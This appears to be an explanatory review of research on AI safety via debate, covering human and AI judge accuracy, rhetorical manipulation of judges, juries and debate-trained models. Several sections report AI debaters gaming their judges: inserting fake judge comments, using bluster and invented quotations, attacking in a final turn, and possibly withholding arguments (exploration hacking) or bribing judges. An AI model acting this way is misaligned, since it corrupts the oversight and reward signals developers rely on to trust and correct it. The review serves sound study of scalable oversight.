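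Developers could use only the verdicts that judges feel sure of. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy in a combined sample rose from 61 to 74 per cent. Raising the minimum to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 per cent and left little more than a quarter of the judgments. This approach also relies on confidence tracking accuracy, and it didn't when people heard a single adviser.

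### AI judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers would like a model to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same task.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

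Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little, unlike for the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which could not see the text. Gemma's decline is more troubling because this small model was right nearly three times in four before the debate but did no better than chance after reading both sides.

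To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told models to hold a true or false view of the general subject and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Debate tended to reinforce Claude Sonnet 4's assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the view was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false view, by contrast, rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model told both to keep a view and to revise it may simply be struggling with conflicting instructions, so these results are weaker evidence about judgment than those in the table.

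Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. Gemma may have been unable to assess Opus 4.5's arguments, while Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit. People benefited, although they presumably knew the least. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not vary the gap in ability while holding everything else constant. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that when models train on debates, an additional rebuttal partly makes up for the judge's weakness.

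### Can rhetoric beat the evidence?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts. Each debater took three turns: an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

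For each of four stories, the researchers produced a plain debate and 16 altered ones. In every altered debate, one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they hear first
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that adds no information
- verbosity, or saying more than necessary

The side making the true accusation used the technique in half the altered debates, and the side making the false one used it in the other half. On average, the technique shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, the honest side would win about 59 per cent of the time when it used the technique and 41 per cent when its opponent did.

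The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and the data do not show that any technique works better than another. The verbose versions contained an additional supporting reason, so part of their effect may come from that reason rather than from their length.

Two design choices probably enlarged the overall effect. First, Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much people are swayed by manipulations that already work on at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness might have less effect. The selection is less of a flaw if the result is taken as a warning about training, since training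 would also favour whatever persuades the judge.

Second, the researchers altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. Exposing such tricks is supposed to be debate's main advantage over a single adviser. The experiment shows that judges do not reliably resist manipulation on their own, but it did not test how well they resist it when an opponent points it out.

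Even apart from the manipulations, the judges did poorly. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker's suspect about six times in ten whether or not that suspect was guilty. The same side went first in every version of a story, and there were only four stories, so the first speakers may have had stronger cases by chance. Overall accuracy was roughly 50 per cent, which shows that hiding the text from the judge doesn't guarantee a useful debate. These debaters worked from a fixed plan for which evidence to use, and the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty.

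### Attention, time and pay

A judge has to put in some work to form an opinion worth reporting. Liu and colleagues paid judges $4.50 for a task they expected to take 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for correctly naming the culprit. If rereading the debate raised a judge's chance of being right from 50 to 70 per cent, she would earn an extra 10 cents on average. At the study's rate of $18 an hour, 10 cents pays for 20 seconds of rereading.

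The researchers used other means to keep people attentive. Participants had to pass a comprehension check, complete a practice round, and spend a minimum time on each speech. Of the 400 who finished, Liu and colleagues excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after similar checks. Both sets of results therefore describe unusually careful readers. A company that collected millions of verdicts without such screening would probably get worse ones, though it is unclear whether careless judges would be easier to manipulate or would barely notice the manipulation.

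Neither study varied pay or time, so neither shows how much more effort would help. In the Nairobi experiment, very large payments made students work longer on reasoning problems but barely improved their answers. Effort may help debate judges more, because many of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded came from overlooking an argument or stopping early, and a judge can avoid both by reading on.

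Judges' accuracy may depend as much on what they focus on as on how much effort they make. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. A checklist of evidence is therefore worth testing, though the gap may exist because more able judges were more likely to notice the physical evidence.

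People who correctly identified the manipulated side were also less likely to have chosen it, at 48 per cent compared with 63 per cent for other participants. Participants were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, so they may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. The difference therefore does not show that warning judges about rhetoric would protect them.

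### Errors that debaters can seek out

The experiments measure how often judges err on questions that researchers chose. In a real debate, Alice can steer towards claims that people misjudge, so judges who err on only one ordinary question in a hundred could still err in every debate. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies this as the main obstacle to turning a measured error rate into a guarantee.

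The post also proposes a way for debate to tolerate some errors by human judges. Before the debate begins, Bob commits to a rule that selects at most a small fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to one of these, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument holds up no matter which errors the judges make, as long as they affect at most that fraction of questions.

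In the discussion, readers objected that nobody can measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. Someone suggested in reply that larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions, so that their answers could be compared with the ordinary judges'. Readers also objected that any single dispute involves only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob can choose his rule after hearing the dispute, he might be able to overturn every answer Alice needs, and true statements would then lose along with false ones.

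A judge may also have weaknesses unrelated to the question being debated. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a debater could try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that the bribe or threat only has to be believable to work.

If a model trained to imitate human judges replaces them, the people's judgments can be wrong, and the model's judgments can differ from theirs. UK AISI's safety case needs a limit on the size of each error. UK AISI expects good human judgments to be among the hardest parts to secure. Emotional and moral bias may matter less in AI research than elsewhere, but faulty reasoning will remain. *Cognitive Science*, a UK AISI research agenda, adds limited attention and prior beliefs as likely causes of error.

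### Would a jury do better?

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win. Exploiting such errors is called judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper urgently calls for solutions to it and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

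Diversity among judges matters because a majority vote corrects a mistake only when most judges don't share it. If judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time with three judges and 71 per cent with seven. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 35 and 29 per cent, so adding judges makes the verdict less reliable.

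After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested juries by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but had not necessarily discussed it. The table shows the share of groups that reached the right verdict.

| Groups | Majority vote before | Majority vote after | Weighted vote before | Weighted vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
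| All 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Most members had a correct general belief | 66.7% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Most members had a mistaken general belief | 19.4% | 41.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The accuracy of weighted voting, which gives more influence to more confident members, rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result in the study. It was right in only two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority, so there is little reason yet to prefer it. Individual members improved by 13 points on average. Voting improved by 19 points because it exaggerates the way members lean, which was towards the false answer before the debate and towards the true one after it. Groups in which most members began with a mistaken general belief still reached the wrong verdict more often than the right one.

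Participants who discussed a debate in small groups after reading it became no more accurate. They went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent correct, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of seven AI judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority were much more likely than the others to change their verdicts, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong.

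Seven-member panels drawn from several models improved from 58 to 64 per cent through discussion. The researchers gave the judges different personas as well as different models, so they cannot say which kind of diversity helped. The debaters also argued for statements chosen in advance, so the experiment did not test how a jury performs when a debater chooses claims to mislead it. Voudouris and colleagues consider this crucial to know.

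## What do debaters learn when they are trained to win?

Reinforcement learning is good at finding a judge's mistakes, which a debater can then exploit. In a typical set-up, one copy of a model, Alice, answers a question and another copy, Bob, criticises her answer. A judge, usually a smaller model that stays the same throughout training, reads both and decides whether Alice is right. If the judge votes eight times and six votes go to Alice, her training reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training a model against a copy of itself is called self-play, and it means that Alice's opponent gets stronger as she improves.

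Training may end before the debaters reach the equilibrium that the proofs describe, or the debaters may never try the arguments that lead there. They may also learn to fool the judge if that is easier than being right.

Once training ends, developers can discard Bob and use only Alice's first answers. In a summary of their paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side regardless of the facts. They accept that he may lie, as long as his attacks make Alice's answers more accurate.

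In an earlier experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to win debates about short stories that the judge could not see (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, whereas training single advisers to persuade the judge brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater a side, so the model earned half its rewards for defending wrong answers. The result shows that training can make debates more useful to a judge, but not that it makes a model's own answers more truthful.

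### When training stops short

Guan and Hou applied prover-estimator debate to questions about long stories, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the main run, training hardly changed the behaviour of Alice, the prover, and her average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with each other, and Bob, the estimator, gave each of them a probability of about 50 per cent.

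Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how training works, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence can't settle this, because the models were small and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. A model that cannot yet write sensible subclaims cannot learn whether honest ones earn more reward. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match another model's verdicts on the subclaims, rather than to win the debate as the theory requires.

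A more capable model could deliberately avoid exploring. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about, so training would never reinforce it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking, and its safety case needs evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. In 2025, AISI did not know how to obtain robust evidence of this. One of its suggestions is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back.

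### Judge hacking with and without an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the best evidence so far that an opponent can improve training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below this but soon overtook it.

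In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the debate version, the judge also read a short criticism from Bob, the opponent. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | Fell while the reward kept rising |
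| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Its lead of two percentage points over the baseline understates the practical benefit, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train the baseline model well past that point.

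Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge had not changed. With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not develop the other tricks.

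Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), and only half of each batch trained Alice. These changes alone would delay hacking, but they explain the higher peak less easily. Comparisons between debaters from slightly earlier and later stages of training showed no clear improvement in Alice after about 40 per cent of training, or in Bob after about 25 per cent. There was no sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies.

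A further experiment suggests why models learn to fool judges so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, while a model trained to persuade the judge lost less of its ability to persuade. The researchers suggest that one trick can fool the judge on almost any problem, while mathematical skill carries over less from one problem to another. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on the others too.

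### Bob learns to fool the judge too

One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose only when the judge rejected them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of his criticisms identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote long criticisms and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects every answer, right and wrong answers both get no reward, so training does not favor the right ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, but they leave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

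They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Alice's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training without an opponent and by training on correct answers. But Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a version with four turns, he first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

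Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers receive more reward than others. Suppose the judge accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive five times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Training will therefore favour correct solutions, although the effect may take a long time to appear because the difference is only 8 percentage points.

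Bob exploited the judge in both experiments when he had the chance, so they agree more than their headline results suggest. Several differences may explain why he did more damage to the judge's verdicts in one of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and others restricted its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, Bob has few real errors to find. If 90 per cent are correct, an honest critic with a perfect judge would win only one debate in ten, so Bob has much more to gain from bluster. The Qwen debaters could also write several hundred words per turn. A stronger judge made the hacking slower and less extreme, so the Llama judge's weakness probably mattered too. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered most.

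The Google DeepMind researchers also weakened their own judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy rose almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies, however, relied on capital letters and accusations against Bob.

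It may be hard to fix this by rewarding Bob for honesty. When the researchers rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly.

### When judges accept wrong answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures how accurate the reward is without training any model on it. One debater, Alice, chose her own answer, and the other, Bob, was free to agree with it. The researchers tested five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges, on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. In three pairings, judges endorsed 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers after a debate than after hearing Alice alone, while rejecting about as many correct ones. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

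To see what this could do for training, suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Being right then adds 0.5 to Alice's average reward. If the judge accepts only 30 per cent of wrong answers, being right adds 0.6.

Accepting ten percentage points more of the correct answers would have the same effect on that average, but accepting wrong answers carries an extra danger. If the judge always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, Alice can earn the full reward by giving that kind every time. Rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward, and Alice may still earn one by presenting the solution differently. Repeated rejections could also do harm, for example by training her to avoid a correct but unfamiliar method.

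The successful pairings had a critic, Bob, who recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and a judge that checked what Bob said. But a critic can also make a judge less careful. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from sessions without Bob. With Bob present, the figure was only 16 to 31 per cent, because the judge tended to summarise his opinion instead of testing it.

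Five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from general ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps when the judge is above a certain capability level.

Bob's opening criticism produced almost all the benefit, and further speeches rarely changed a verdict. This is consistent with the Google DeepMind finding that a reply helps a weak judge. Nobody had trained these debaters to fool their judges, so Alice had fewer deceptive attacks to answer.

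### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selected the ones that scored best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a criticism of each solution reversed the decline. Selecting the most effective criticisms as well brought no significant further gain, which suggests that Bob, the critic, may not need training.

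In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, Alice did no better against a fixed critic than with no critic at all, so the researchers consider it essential to train both sides together. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions the model has already written, while reinforcement learning can teach Alice a trick that works on every problem and that a fixed Bob would never learn to expose. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

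### Learning from an unreliable judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many wrong answers debaters must give before they learn to answer correctly. In each round, the debaters face a question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear the verdict. They don't know in advance how the judge will respond to an argument, and nobody ever tells them the correct answer.

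Suppose the best possible learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfectly reliable judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some settings, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 10 and the judge errs 100 times, every learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning, the learner is shown the correct answer after each attempt. If 100 of those answers were false, a similar learner could keep its mistakes much closer to 100. Debate is harder partly because a learner who hears only verdicts never finds out which of its own answers were wrong.

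This result is for the worst case, where the judge's errors occur where they do the most damage. Real training can go much better. Google DeepMind's judge could solve only two-thirds of the problems, but with Bob's help it trained Alice to solve nearly three-quarters.

Lechner and colleagues also show how an overly agreeable opponent can prevent learning. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and Alice can support her answer with either of two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever Bob says. The other is weak, and if she uses it the judge believes Bob. Alice starts with a random answer and argument, and tries a new combination only when she loses. If Bob always objects, she loses 1.5 times on average before she finds the right answer and the decisive argument. If Bob always agrees, there is a one in four chance that she starts with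 the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins every round and never corrects her mistake.

Agreeing is optimal if Bob only wants to minimise his losses against a perfect Alice, because he would lose every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which gives him a reason to object. Self-play gives him a similar incentive, since he does better by objecting whenever he can beat the Alice he actually faces.

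Their next example shows that debaters may still learn less as opponents than as partners. The answer to most questions is no, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will persuade the judge, so Bob beats her half the time. For one special question, the judge always announces the correct answer, whatever the debaters say. Alice wants to limit her losses in the worst case, and the best she can guarantee is to lose no more than half the rounds. She can do that by tossing a coin whenever the special question comes up, even though the judge has already told her the answer. If that question comes up every time, she is wrong in half the rounds, while two debaters who both want to answer correctly would make at most one mistake.

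Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring training with cooperating agents. But the example depends on Alice's target being so easy to meet, and a model that got more reward for each win would soon stop tossing coins. Cooperation is also hard to train, because developers can't reward two partners for reaching the correct answer when nobody knows what it is. If developers reward both for winning the judge's approval, both gain by fooling the judge, and neither has a reason to expose the other.

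### Tasks without checkable answers

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could detect judge hacking. Developers most need debate for questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a coding agent has respected its user's intentions. A judge can check a mathematical solution by redoing the calculation, but may find it much harder to spot a persuasive mistake in a research plan. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest measuring progress on such tasks with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. That would expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors that both judges make.

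The Google DeepMind debates were also much simpler than the ones in the theory. Alice's solution received one criticism and sometimes a reply, and the debaters did not narrow their dispute to one small claim that a person could check. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so Alice could earn the full reward for bad reasoning that happened to produce the right number. Even if the judge noticed a flaw, it might still have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was wrong, which removes much of the advantage of debate.

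Gains in accuracy also don't show that debate makes a model less inclined to deceive. In one test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, with or without Bob. But training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and the researchers have not yet tried the same test on a model that has learned to mislead.
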